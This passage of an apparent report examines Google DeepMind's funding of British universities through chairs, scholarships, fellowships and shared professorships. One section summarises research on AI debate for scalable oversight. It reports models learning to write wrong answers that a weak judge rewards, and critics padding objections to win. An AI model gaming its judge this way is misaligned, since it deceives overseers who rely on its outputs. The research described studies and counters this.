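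No announcement of the job has come to light, nor has any statement of how he divides his week. UCL's promise of academic freedom covers his work as a professor but can't cover his work as the company's employee. The two roles could conflict in his own field, because Google DeepMind also builds weather models. If one of his PhD students found a serious flaw in one of those models, as her supervisor he would want her to publish quickly, but as a director he would owe loyalty to colleagues at the company and might know confidential details about the model. A university can keep a donor off its appointment board, but that doesn't prevent a conflict that arises later from a second salary.

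There are reasons not to overstate this. Deisenroth had worked on data-efficient learning for years before he took the company job, and nothing on record suggests that Google DeepMind has interfered with a UCL paper. His group has had this kind of overlap before: Mihaela Rosca, who joined DeepMind in 2016, did her PhD there between 2020 and 2023. The arrangement may also help his students if it gives them better access to computing power and to people who build large models. But of these chairs, the Google DeepMind chair at UCL now has the holder closest to the donor and the least public terms. No reply from Deisenroth, UCL or the company on the question of independence has been found.

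Bronstein is also the founding scientific director for AI at Aithyra, a biomedical AI institute in Vienna, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Michael Bronstein*. DeepMind, which funded his Oxford chair, doesn't employ him there, so the post doesn't tie him more closely to the company and may make him less dependent on it. Oxford is more likely to lose out, because it shares his time with an institute in another country, and the split isn't public. The Vienna job also gives him another reason to concentrate on biology, which makes a later turn towards alignment less likely.

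He has combined university and company work for much of his career. For three years he held his chair at Imperial while heading graph learning research at Twitter, which had bought his start-up Fabula AI in 2019. He has also won research awards from Google and Amazon and a large public fellowship, so he has reason to be grateful to several funders besides DeepMind.

The closest thing to a reply on independence came from the donor, DeepMind, before the Vienna post. When Oxford appointed Bronstein, Obum Ekeke, who ran DeepMind's university relations, praised his "deep experience working across academia and industry simultaneously". DeepMind evidently saw the double career as a qualification for the chair. It had an interest in that view because it shares many of its own researchers with universities.

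## Master's scholarships, doctoral studentships and postdoctoral fellowships

DeepMind began paying for scholarships in 2017 and added postdoctoral fellowships in the 2022/23 academic year. Its funding can influence what students do next more than it can influence the holders of its three British chairs, who were professors whose interests were already set. A master's student usually hasn't chosen a specialism, and a new PhD student is still settling on one.

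### How a master's scholarship works

Under the original scheme, students applied to a university for a place on a course in the usual way, and could then compete for the scholarship under rules that the university set. According to Google DeepMind's *Education*, an older version of the company's page on its schemes, universities chose the winners from students who already held offers, and the company took no part. The scholarship therefore couldn't help anyone get admitted, only help admitted students afford to come.

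A scholarship normally paid for tuition, living costs, equipment and a trip to an academic conference. In a few cases the student already had funding from the university or department, and the company's money topped it up.

Imperial College London's *Google DeepMind Scholarships* lists two awards in the Department of Computing for 2024/25, one for a Home student (who pays the lower fees charged to UK residents) and one for an Overseas student. Each paid full tuition plus £25,320, made up of a £21,420 stipend, £1,700 for equipment and £2,200 for travel.

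To be considered for a DeepMind scholarship at Imperial, applicants had to hold an offer for the MSc in Artificial Intelligence or one of two other eligible degrees by 17 May 2024. In the following weeks the department invited offer-holders to apply for the scholarship and gave them two weeks to send in the form. There were two awards, but one was for Home students, so a woman from abroad could compete for only one. Unsuccessful applicants kept their places but had to find the fees elsewhere. Applicants had to apply for the degree before they knew whether they could pay for it, which probably put off some of the people the scheme was trying to reach.

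Google DeepMind reserved the scholarships for "underrepresented groups" and let each university decide which groups that meant. Imperial required applicants to be women, members of an under-represented ethnic minority, or both. Cambridge limits its awards to female and Black students, according to the Cambridge Trust's *DeepMind Scholarship*. Queen Mary University of London set the same limit for its three awards for 2024/25.

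The eligible courses also varied by university. Cambridge offered scholarships for master's degrees in advanced computer science, machine learning and scientific computing. Queen Mary's list included AI for drug discovery and AI in the biosciences. UCL had awards in computer science, neuroscience, and science, technology and society. A UCL student of science, technology and society might have written about how governments should regulate AI, which is closer to AI policy than to alignment.

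Scholars could also ask for a mentor from the company for up to one academic year. According to Google DeepMind's older page, mentors are not supervisors and don't help with research topics or directions. Maja Pavlovic, who took Queen Mary's MSc in AI in 2022/23, said her mentor helped her understand research methods and navigate PhD applications. She then began a PhD at Queen Mary. She also said she couldn't have done the master's without the money because she didn't qualify for a student loan. Queen Mary published her remarks while thanking the donor, so they aren't a neutral sample, but her point about the loan is specific and believable.

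### Scale and the move to the Martingale Foundation

Google DeepMind had funded scholarships at 26 universities in 13 countries by September 2024, according to the Martingale Foundation's *Martingale Postgraduate Foundation Partners with Google DeepMind to Fund Scholarships*. An older Google DeepMind page lists master's awards at seven British universities: Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Imperial, Oxford, Queen Mary and UCL.

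Nobody seems to have published the number of British scholars. Queen Mary reported 26 between 2019 and the spring or summer of 2024. If the other six universities had taken as many, the British total would be 182. This is a crude guess because Queen Mary may be unusual and the scheme had started two years earlier elsewhere. By an equally rough estimate, if fees averaged £25,000, an award on Imperial's terms would cost about £50,000, and 182 awards about £9 million. The £3.5 million that DeepMind gave for the Cambridge chair would have paid for about 70 awards.

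Queen Mary's 26 scholars average about five a year, so the three awards it offered for 2024/25 were fewer than usual. The company's worldwide donations also fell sharply in 2024, but a decline at one university is weak evidence that the two are connected.

The Martingale Foundation dates the announcement of its partnership with Google DeepMind to 20 September 2024. The charity had started two years before with money from XTX Markets, a trading firm, and until then had supported students in the mathematical sciences. Martingale took over the UK master's awards from 2025 entry, although Google DeepMind writes that Martingale will deliver them in 2026. Martingale took applications for 2025 entry until 27 October 2024, and Obum Ekeke, Google DeepMind's head of education partnerships, spoke at the time of supporting a UK cohort in 2025.

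The handover changed who could apply. Martingale selects students from low socioeconomic backgrounds, on the grounds that they are eight times less likely than their more privileged peers to take a master's degree. A woman from a rich family could have won a Queen Mary award in 2024 but not a Martingale one in 2025, while a white man from a poor family could have won only the Martingale one. Martingale still hopes to attract women and ethnic minorities from poorer homes. Google DeepMind has also dropped the statement that its scholarships are for under-represented groups from its current page, without giving a reason.

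Six of the original seven universities, all but Imperial, agreed to host the new scholars. The scholars still have their fees and research costs covered, and they receive a tax-free stipend, a mentor from DeepMind and a place on Martingale's development programme.

In *Welcoming the 2025 Martingale Scholars*, the Martingale Foundation reports over 60 offers for 2025 for master's and PhD courses in mathematics, statistics and AI, so Google DeepMind's scholars are among them. The company is one of several donors. When the foundation pledged to support 800 scholars by 2030, it had raised more than £25 million from backers including the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Alzheimer's Research UK.

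Since 2023, Google DeepMind has also funded Research Ready, a scheme that gives undergraduates paid summer research placements. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Google DeepMind Research Ready evaluation* reports 132 placements at 12 UK universities in summer 2025.

### Where the scholars went

No public figures on the scholars' later careers have been found. DeepMind could probably collect them, as it has been in touch with at least some former scholars. In an interview with a member of staff, it described marking the scheme's fifth anniversary with an online Scholars Summit for mentors, students and alumni. The universities also hold records, but each university's would cover only its own scholars.

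The remaining evidence is a few personal accounts, most of them written during the degree. The University of Cambridge's *DeepMind Scholars at Cambridge* includes Jennifer White, who had spent three years as a software engineer in the defence industry, was interested in language processing and was considering a PhD. Another Cambridge scholar had worked on self-driving vehicles and wanted a research career that did some social good. Imperial College London's *DeepMind scholarships* includes a scholar who planned to build AI-based technology for the brain and use it in healthcare. None of these plans involves alignment. Four people, counting Pavlovic, are far too few to estimate a rate from, and universities choose whom to feature.

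Martingale's AI scholars can't fill the gap yet because the first started in autumn 2025, and those on one-year courses have only just finished.

Everyone who applied for Imperial's scholarship already held an offer for one of the same three degrees, so the unsuccessful applicants are a fair comparison group for judging what difference the money made. If the department kept the application forms, it could compare them with the recipients, but with only two awards a year it would need many years of forms to learn much.

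### Doctoral studentships

A PhD lasts three or four years and trains a specialist, so one doctoral studentship probably affects a field's research more than several master's awards do. Less public information is available about the doctoral studentships. Google DeepMind's older page lists a "limited" number of PhD scholarships at Cambridge, Imperial, Oxford and Queen Mary but doesn't give the figure.

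The company appears on that list for both master's and doctoral awards at Oxford, where a PhD is called a DPhil. The University of Oxford's *New Google DeepMind funding to help diversify AI and machine learning research* says only that it supported scholarships for "graduate students", which covers both, so the number of Oxford DPhil students it paid for and their subjects are unknown. UCL has three sets of master's awards, the most of any British university, but isn't on the doctoral list. The studentship that came with its chair was promised separately.

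Cambridge's terms come closest to steering the research. The Cambridge Trust, which administers the awards, opens them to PhD students in computer science and in adjacent fields "relevant to DeepMind's aims". That phrase excludes very little, since DeepMind's aims have ranged from board games to protein structure, and a PhD on alignment would qualify easily. The supervisor has much more say than DeepMind over what a doctoral student researches.

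Three arrangements can all lead to the description "DeepMind-funded PhD":

| Arrangement | What the company pays | What it shows about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Full studentship | Fees and living costs, usually for the whole degree | The company may have made the PhD possible |
| Top-up | An addition to funding that the student already has | The student would probably have done the PhD anyway |
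| Partnership with a programme | Possibly nothing towards any student's costs | Very little without a record of who paid |

The last row matters most for centres for doctoral training, which train PhD students in yearly cohorts, mostly with public money and usually with companies as partners. A partner might sponsor a student, or it might instead offer internships, set a project or send someone to give a talk, and a company's logo on a centre's website doesn't show which. Google DeepMind's list doesn't show this either, because it is organised by university. The only safe basis for counting a student at such a centre as company-funded is a record of the award itself, such as the acknowledgements in a thesis.

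### The Academic Fellowships

Seven universities and one research institute in Britain have announced or advertised ten Google DeepMind Academic Fellowships.

| Host | Year | Subject in the advert or announcement | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Mary | 2022 | Machine learning | Rendani Mbuvha |
| Cambridge | 2022/23 | Computer science or AI | Peter Ochieng |
| UCL (first) | 2022/23 | Sustainable AI | David Adelani |
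| Birmingham | Advertised 2023 | Computer science, AI and its applications | None found |
| Imperial | 2023/24 round | AI and related fields | Shamsuddeen Muhammad |
| Edinburgh | 2023/24 round | Not stated | Sreedurga Gogulapati |
| Oxford | Advertised 2024 | AI or machine learning | None found |
| UCL (second) | Advertised 2024, holder started 2026 | Sustainable AI | Atnafu Tonja |
| Fleming Initiative, Imperial | Advertised 2025 | AI and antimicrobial resistance | None found |
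| Wellcome Sanger Institute | Advertised 2026 | AI and genomics | Due in winter 2026/27 |

It is uncertain whether Tonja was appointed through the second UCL advert. University College London's *Senior Research Fellow (Google DeepMind Academic Fellow)* (2024) offered initial funding until October 2027, but Tonja started a three-year fellowship in March 2026, so UCL may have advertised again.

Most of the posts last three years, but the University of Cambridge's *DeepMind Academic Fellow in Computer Science (Fixed Term)* offers five. The University of Birmingham promised to move its fellow into an open-ended assistant professorship after three years, subject to probation, so a temporary gift could lead to a permanent job that the university pays for. Besides doing research, fellows teach, supervise and act as role models. At Imperial, Muhammad would spend at least 70% of his time on research,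 according to Idle's *Computing welcomes Dr. Shamsuddeen Muhammad as Google DeepMind Academic Fellow*. Several hosts particularly encouraged Black applicants.

The programme costs much less than the chairs. Advertised starting salaries ranged from £44,414 at Birmingham in 2023 to £61,534 at UCL in 2024. If the Cambridge post lasts five years and the other nine last three years each, the ten posts total 32 years. At £55,000 a year, the salaries would come to £1.76 million, about half of what DeepMind paid for the Cambridge chair. Pensions and research costs would add to this.

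### Does the company direct the fellows' research?

Google DeepMind says that fellows "are free to pursue any research direction they wish". The early fellowships fit this description fairly well. Queen Mary, Cambridge, Birmingham, Imperial and Oxford required little more than that fellows work in AI or computer science, and the fellows arrived with their own research topics.

The University of Cambridge's *Dr Peter Ochieng appointed first DeepMind Academic Fellow in Computer Science* describes an app from his earlier research in Kenya that helps farmers diagnose sick poultry. It has to handle open questions, such as what a chicken is suffering from, and narrow ones, such as whether it has Newcastle disease. Ochieng wants such apps to work in local languages and on cheap phones, which means shrinking the models behind them. One way is distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large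 one. If a farmer describes a sick hen and the large model gives Newcastle disease a 70% chance, bronchitis 20% and something else 10%, the small model learns to reproduce all three numbers instead of only the top answer. It therefore also learns which diseases the large model cannot easily distinguish.

UCL did name a subject in its advert, asking the fellow to set a research agenda "in the context of Sustainable AI". Adelani, the first holder, works on language and speech processing for languages with little digital text, according to Schmidt Sciences' *David Ifeoluwa Adelani*, and is now an assistant professor at McGill University in Canada. Tonja works on the same problem. UCL either interpreted sustainability very broadly or did not require the fellows' work to fit the subject closely.

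Tonja told MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university where he had worked before, that what mattered most to him about the fellowship was "that I get to continue in the research domain" he had been working on.

The two newest posts are much narrower. Imperial College London's *Google DeepMind Academic Fellow* (2025) offers "any research direction they wish", but only in work on AI and antimicrobial resistance, the process by which microbes adapt to the drugs that kill them. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *New AI in genomics fellowship with the Sanger Institute and Google DeepMind* also promises complete freedom. However, the institute's *Google DeepMind Fellowship in Genomics and AI* says that the salary and research fund are for tackling a "pre-defined" Grand Challenge in genomics, so fellows can choose how to approach the problem but do not define it themselves.

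The company can keep the exact terms of its promise and still influence what is studied, because the donor and the host agree on a field before anyone applies. At Imperial, it had already been involved in the field for some time. Cooper's *Fleming Initiative and Google DeepMind launch fellowship on AI for AMR* mentions an earlier joint report in which the two partners called for more training in this area. Both fields are also the hosts' own specialities and serious public problems, so the choice doesn't show that the company was buying research for its own use.

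The company's researchers can also influence fellows through ordinary contact. Birmingham's advert said that DeepMind would neither direct nor influence the research, but would welcome collaboration where interests matched. Muhammad, in *Joining Imperial College London as a Google DeepMind Academic Fellow*, wrote that he would work with DeepMind researchers as part of the programme. Oxford's fellow reported to Yee Whye Teh (University of Oxford, 2024), who is listed as both an Oxford professor and a Google DeepMind research scientist (ELLIS Oxford, *Yee Whye Teh*). One of the company's scientists therefore managed the fellow, even if the company itself gave no instructions.

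### Were any of the posts for safety or alignment?

No advert or announcement for these fellowships lists AI safety or alignment as the subject. An alignment researcher could have applied for the fellowships at Queen Mary, Cambridge, Birmingham or Oxford, or for Imperial's first post, since all five were open to most work in AI. The genomics and antimicrobial resistance posts would have excluded nearly all alignment researchers.

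Of the six known holders, Ochieng, Adelani and Tonja work on language technology, and Mbuvha came to Queen Mary as an actuary and machine learning researcher. The announcements of Muhammad's appointment don't give his research topic. The University of Edinburgh's *Sreedurga Gogulapati* (2024) places Gogulapati in the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science but doesn't give a research topic either. None of the other four appears to be an alignment researcher.

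The closest case is Tonja's work on Afri-MCQA, a test of AI models' knowledge of African cultures that he helped build before he came to London. It has more than 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in 15 African languages, with matching questions in English, so researchers can tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or just can't use it in the local language. Many leading models did badly. The results could help prevent harm, for instance if a clinic used them to rule out a model that would misinterpret its patients, and a broad definition of AI safety might include such work. It isn't alignment research, though, because Afri-MCQA measures only a model's knowledge.

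The programme's purpose partly explains this. Google DeepMind set up the fellowships to bring under-represented researchers into academic careers, and for the first few years it mostly left the subject open. That explanation is weaker for 2025 and 2026, when the company funded posts specifically in antimicrobial resistance and genomics. It could have paid for an alignment fellowship on the same model for perhaps a few hundred thousand pounds. It may have preferred to support alignment through its safety team's mentoring and outside collaborations.

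## Professors who work for DeepMind and a university at once

In October 2014, nine months after confirming that it was buying DeepMind, Google hired the seven founders of two young University of Oxford spin-offs to work at DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, Phil Blunsom, Edward Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann had started Dark Blue Labs to help computers understand human language. Andrew Zisserman, Karen Simonyan and Max Jaderberg had started Vision Factory to recognise objects, actions and text in images. The three professors among them, de Freitas, Blunsom and Zisserman, kept part-time posts at Oxford.

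### The Oxford agreement

Google also recruited three doctoral students, Misha Denil, Nal Kalchbrenner and Ziyu Wang, according to the University of Oxford. The company promised a "significant seven-figure contribution", which the departments of computer science and engineering science would share. The partnership would include student internships, joint lectures and workshops.

The exact sum doesn't seem to be public. *Google teams up with Oxford University to advance artificial intelligence research* (The Next Web, 2014) called it undisclosed, and a "seven-figure" sum is between £1 million and £10 million. *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* (Tobe, 2014) cites a Financial Times estimate that the two companies cost about $50 million. At the time, £10 million was worth about $16 million, so if the estimate is right, Google paid the companies' owners at least three times what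 it gave the departments.

The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell's *Oxford joins Google in Artificial Intelligence partnership* quotes Hermann's prediction that the money would create "significant numbers of extra scholarships" for doctoral students. Nobody appears to have published the number of scholarships that followed. The computer science department told the paper that a strong London group with Oxford ties would give its students more career options. Paul Logan, a visiting student, was less enthusiastic and thought the company wanted market share and the university wanted publicity and research funding.

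Two of the three professors, de Freitas and Blunsom, no longer seem to hold both posts. The University of Oxford's *People* lists them as past members of its AI group. Zisserman might still hold both, but no current record of his two posts has turned up. He worked in engineering, so the Oxford list wouldn't cover him.

### Two employers and one working week

Millman reported in *Google snaps up two companies in artificial intelligence push* that Google didn't disclose the terms of the 2014 deal, and no contract for a shared post at DeepMind has become public since. The rest of this section therefore relies on general employment practice and British law, and a particular contract could differ.

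If a professor on £100,000 cuts her university work to one day a week, the university pays her £20,000 and the company sets her pay for the other four days. The university saves £80,000, enough to employ a junior lecturer. If it hires one, students lose little teaching, but if the money goes into the general budget, they lose four-fifths of a professor's time. Honorary professors don't raise this problem, but the university can't require them to teach because they are unpaid.

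Ownership of inventions is harder to divide between two employers than salary. Under the Patents Act 1977, an invention generally belongs to the employer if the employee made it in the course of her normal duties. When a professor has two employers, ownership depends on which employer's duties she was performing. If she spends four days a week at the company on training models with less data, and on the fifth day she and a student find a new way to do it, both employers can argue that the invention is theirs. The student normally isn't an employee of either and owns her own contribution unless she has signed it away. During an internship at the company, though, the student works for it, so the rule for employees applies to her.

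Publication causes similar trouble, because a university doesn't normally require professors to get permission to publish, while a company usually reviews its staff's papers first. If the new method draws on something confidential that the professor learned at the company on Monday, the student's thesis chapter could have to wait for the company's approval, even though she has never worked there.

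Students gain most from a supervisor in industry when their project overlaps with the supervisor's company work, because the supervisor knows which methods fail on large models and which problems are still open. Keeping student projects well away from that work is the obvious fix, but it would reduce this benefit. The problem is worse in alignment than in most subjects. A student studying how a commercial model misbehaves would benefit from an insider's knowledge, but would also be working on what the company is most likely to want to keep quiet.

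Students can also gain a job. In 2014, Google recruited three doctoral students at the same time as the professors. But students may get less supervision. A professor with eight students who spends one eight-hour day a week at the university has at most an hour a week for each, and less once she has lectured or sat on a committee.

### Who has held both

| Person | University | University post | Paid or honorary | Latest record |
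|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nando de Freitas | Oxford | Professor | Paid | Past member of Oxford's AI group |
| Phil Blunsom | Oxford | Professor | Paid | Past member of Oxford's AI group |
| Andrew Zisserman | Oxford | Professor | Paid | No current record found |
| Yee Whye Teh | Oxford | Professor | Not stated | Both posts |
| David Silver | UCL | Professor | Not stated | Left Google DeepMind |
| Tim Rocktäschel | UCL | Professor | Not stated | Both posts, on an undated page |
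| Edward Grefenstette | UCL | Honorary professor | Honorary | Both posts in November 2025 |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial | Professor | Not stated | No current record found |
| Petar Veličković | Cambridge | Affiliated lecturer | Probably honorary | No current record found |

Records show both posts for three of these nine people. Another three have left at least one post, and the other three cases are unresolved. The rows for Shanahan and Veličković are based only on how people have usually described them. The table leaves out Deisenroth, who holds UCL's DeepMind-funded chair and works at the company, and safety researchers with Oxford affiliations.

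Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is the clearest recent departure from DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. A professor who does this can in principle keep his university title, and his students then have a supervisor with a stake in a different company.

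Grefenstette's entry is reliable because its source, OxAI Society's *Fireside Chat* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave in Oxford, is dated. Rocktäschel's entry may be out of date because his page is undated and many senior people left Google DeepMind in 2026.

The "Paid or honorary" column is the least certain. Most biographies give only the title "professor", so four of the nine entries are marked "not stated". Someone who runs a laboratory and takes on doctoral students probably has a salary, but Grefenstette's title is honorary even though his name is on a good deal of UCL work.

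### The UCL lab and its debate experiment

Rocktäschel has led the Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge Lab (DARK Lab) at UCL. He did his PhD there with a scholarship from Microsoft and later a fellowship from Google. Public money paid for Grefenstette's doctorate, according to *Edward Grefenstette*, his old Oxford page. He went from Dark Blue Labs to DeepMind, then to Facebook's AI laboratory and the start-up Cohere, before returning to Google DeepMind, according to Applied ML Days' *Edward Grefenstette*.

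The two professors and eight others wrote *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), which reports an alignment experiment led by Akbir Khan, then at UCL. The experiment tested debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

The experiment used reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turns back, and the two answers are low fuel and mutiny. One copy of a language model argues for fuel and another argues for mutiny. Both have read the story, but the judge, a person or a language model, has not.

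The debate runs for three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having read everything from the earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and a tool marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text. The judge then picks an answer. Language models tend to favour a debater based on the order in which the two appear, so the team ran each language model's judgement twice with the order swapped.

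The comparison condition was "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The researchers ran it once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

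A language model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading it.

Khan and his colleagues also wanted to know whether debate gets better or worse as the debaters become more persuasive. They had each model write up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model chose the one a judge would find most convincing. This method doesn't require known correct answers, which matters because nobody will have them for the questions people would most want help with.

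They then rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each model got one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The rating for the correct answer was higher, and the gap widened as the models became more persuasive. Judges' accuracy rose too. With consultants the reverse happened, because practice at persuading helped them most when they were wrong, and no opponent was there to point it out.

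For the human tests, the team recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a trial phase. The judges made 953 decisions in the final phase. Debate beat consultancy both when the judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and, more narrowly, when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make the judges more accurate in debates. The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. In the read-only debates, they answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence and got 94% of those right.

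When a human judge chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, often by choosing poor quotations. Better models might fix that. Two other limits are more serious. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text, whereas a future system might also reason better than its supervisor. The judge could also rely on verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and his colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct.

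### Whose work was it?

This alignment research had two supervisors with Google DeepMind careers, but it shows little sign of the company's involvement. Four of the ten authors, including both professors, gave UCL as their affiliation, four gave Anthropic, a rival, and none gave Google DeepMind. The experiments used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and none from Google. A public research council, a charitable fund and a UCL award paid for Khan, while the MATS training programme helped to pay for two others. Available biographies don't give the dates when the two professors joined the company (or rejoined it, in Grefenstette's case), so they may have done much of the advising before or just after that.

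The contributions note lists Rocktäschel and Grefenstette among six people who advised on the research, and credits Ethan Perez of Anthropic with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". This suggests that a supervisor's shared or honorary post can leave a student free to do alignment work with a competitor of the supervisor's employer, though it would be a stretch to call the research a product of DeepMind's university ties.

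It also wasn't typical of the group. ML Anthology lists 54 publications under *Grefenstette, Edward*, and the entries around this one cover how language models learn to reason from their training data, how to judge the actions of a program that learns by trial and error, and how to control humanoid robots. Going by their titles, none of those has alignment as its stated aim.

### What became of the result by 2026

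Within months, Google DeepMind's safety team extended the design from one kind of task to nine, including mathematics, coding and questions about images, and generated about five million model responses (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, as it had at UCL. On the other tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave it a small advantage or none.

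So some of the 28-point gain for language models at UCL probably came from debaters fetching evidence that the judge couldn't access. That is useful, but it differs from helping a judge follow an argument that is too hard for it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when the harder kind of help works. One model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, and another agrees or disagrees with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, and in the other two it made no difference. Where the critic helped, it was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims. Where it didn't, the judge treated the criticism as testimony and checked less than before. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are very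 few.

All of this concerns models that argue without learning from the outcome. The original proposal was to train models on debate, and the company's first good evidence on that came in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to check what was happening.

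Without debate, the model's reward is the judge's opinion of each solution, and the model soon learns to write wrong solutions that the judge likes. With debate, a second copy of the model criticises each solution before the judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong held steady for much longer with debate. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which the researchers think matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

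This worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. Without one, the critic wrote more and more until the judge sided with it almost every time. The UCL team had capped its debaters at 150 words for a related reason, and Google DeepMind's caps also went up to 150. But a limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

Debate also has to work for human judges, since the plan is ultimately for people to stay in charge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects with 507 human participants. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028), while a single consultant didn't help. Most language model judges gained little, and some seemed to get worse. The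 human judges' 57.6% is still far below the 88% at UCL, where the judges had training and verified quotations, and would be a poor basis for supervising anything dangerous.

This line of work has therefore continued, but it has moved from a university to Google DeepMind. The 2024 paper came from a university with help from Anthropic. The training experiment of August 2026 used a private dataset and training method, so a university group can't repeat it exactly, and its authors all did the work at Google DeepMind. One of them, Noah Siegel, has the same name as a doctoral student in Deisenroth's UCL group who lists no research topic. They are probably the same person, in which case that group does contain an alignment researcher, though one who publishes that work under Google DeepMind's name.

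### Did the companies drain the departments?

Critics say companies have taken the best AI researchers out of universities, leaving fewer people to teach and less research in public hands. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, using the publication records of 60,701 AI researchers. About 8% (4,751) had moved from a university to a company. Researchers moved in both directions, but more went to industry than left it, and the gap was growing.

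The 8% understates the loss if the people who moved were unusually good, and they probably were. Their papers had about three times as many citations on average as those of people who stayed. At the five highest-ranked institutions, a quarter of all job moves by AI researchers were into companies.

In a simple model by Jurowetzki and colleagues, researchers who published on deep learning, the kind of AI that DeepMind is known for, were about 1.8 times as likely as others to move to a company in a given year. This fell to about 1.2 times once the model also accounted for citations and co-authors. Companies seem to have wanted well-cited people as much as expertise in a particular method.

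One study measured how moving to industry affected academics' influence by matching each one who moved with a similar one who stayed and comparing how often others cited the two. The movers' influence rose at first, then declined as they spent longer in industry. This may mean that the public loses good research, or that the research continues but less of it is published, which is nearly as bad for everyone outside the company.

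Students may also be worse off when professors take industry jobs. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester, whose findings appear in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), counted 221 professors at North American universities who accepted such jobs between 2004 and 2018. Where departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher, 13% fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later went on to found AI companies. Founding companies is an indirect but countable measure of the quality of their education.

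Neither study settles the question for shared posts. Jurowetzki and colleagues assigned each researcher to one institution per year, the one that appeared on most of that person's papers. A professor who taught at Oxford throughout the year would count as still in academia if she published five papers from Oxford and four from DeepMind, but as having left if those numbers were reversed.

Defenders of shared posts say that the professors are still there to teach. Demis Hassabis made this argument in 2014, when he said that the three professors would "continue to spend part of their time" at Oxford and that the partnership showed DeepMind's commitment to British academia. The argument is reasonable if a professor would otherwise have moved to DeepMind full-time, as de Freitas may well have done. According to Deep Learning Indaba, which runs machine learning events in Africa, he joined Oxford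 only in 2013, after years as a professor in Canada, so he had little to tie him to Oxford.

Blunsom's case is less comforting. Oxford professors often have a college post as well, in which they teach undergraduates in small groups. St Hugh's College's *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind* (2014) says that he would "remain on leave" from his. He was already on leave, so DeepMind can't take the blame for the start of it, but the shared post preserved his research at Oxford while somebody else did his college teaching. And with both men now on the list of past members, the arrangement looks in hindsight more like a slow exit than a lasting one. (Twelve years is a long time, and they might have left Oxford anyway.)

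No university seems to have published the records that would settle the argument: teaching hours and doctoral supervision before and after each appointment, and whether the department used the salary money it saved to hire.

DeepMind's ability to attract and keep staff has meanwhile weakened. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 technical staff at ten AI firms. DeepMind made 49% of these firms' research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, in the spring of 2023 it was hiring about 12 people for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it was hiring only about two.

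Departures from DeepMind are little comfort to universities. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Nolan doesn't give the share who returned to academia. Others founded companies, and Fortune (2026) counts Silver's among the "neolabs", a new generation of AI companies now competing for the same graduates. A department that lost people mainly to DeepMind ten years ago now has to compete with several richer employers.

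### Publication and leaving terms

The company's publishing rules matter as much as the hours to a professor with two employers. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish, especially work that might expose weaknesses in a product or give away a valuable technique. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. The report is probably right in outline, since the company didn't deny it in that reply, but the policy itself isn't public.

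A six-month embargo lasts a seventh as long as a three-and-a-half-year PhD. If a student's main result needs DeepMind's approval because her supervisor or a co-author works there, an embargo could delay it past a conference deadline and into the next year's round of job applications. The rule may never apply to a UCL student whose co-authors all list only university affiliations.

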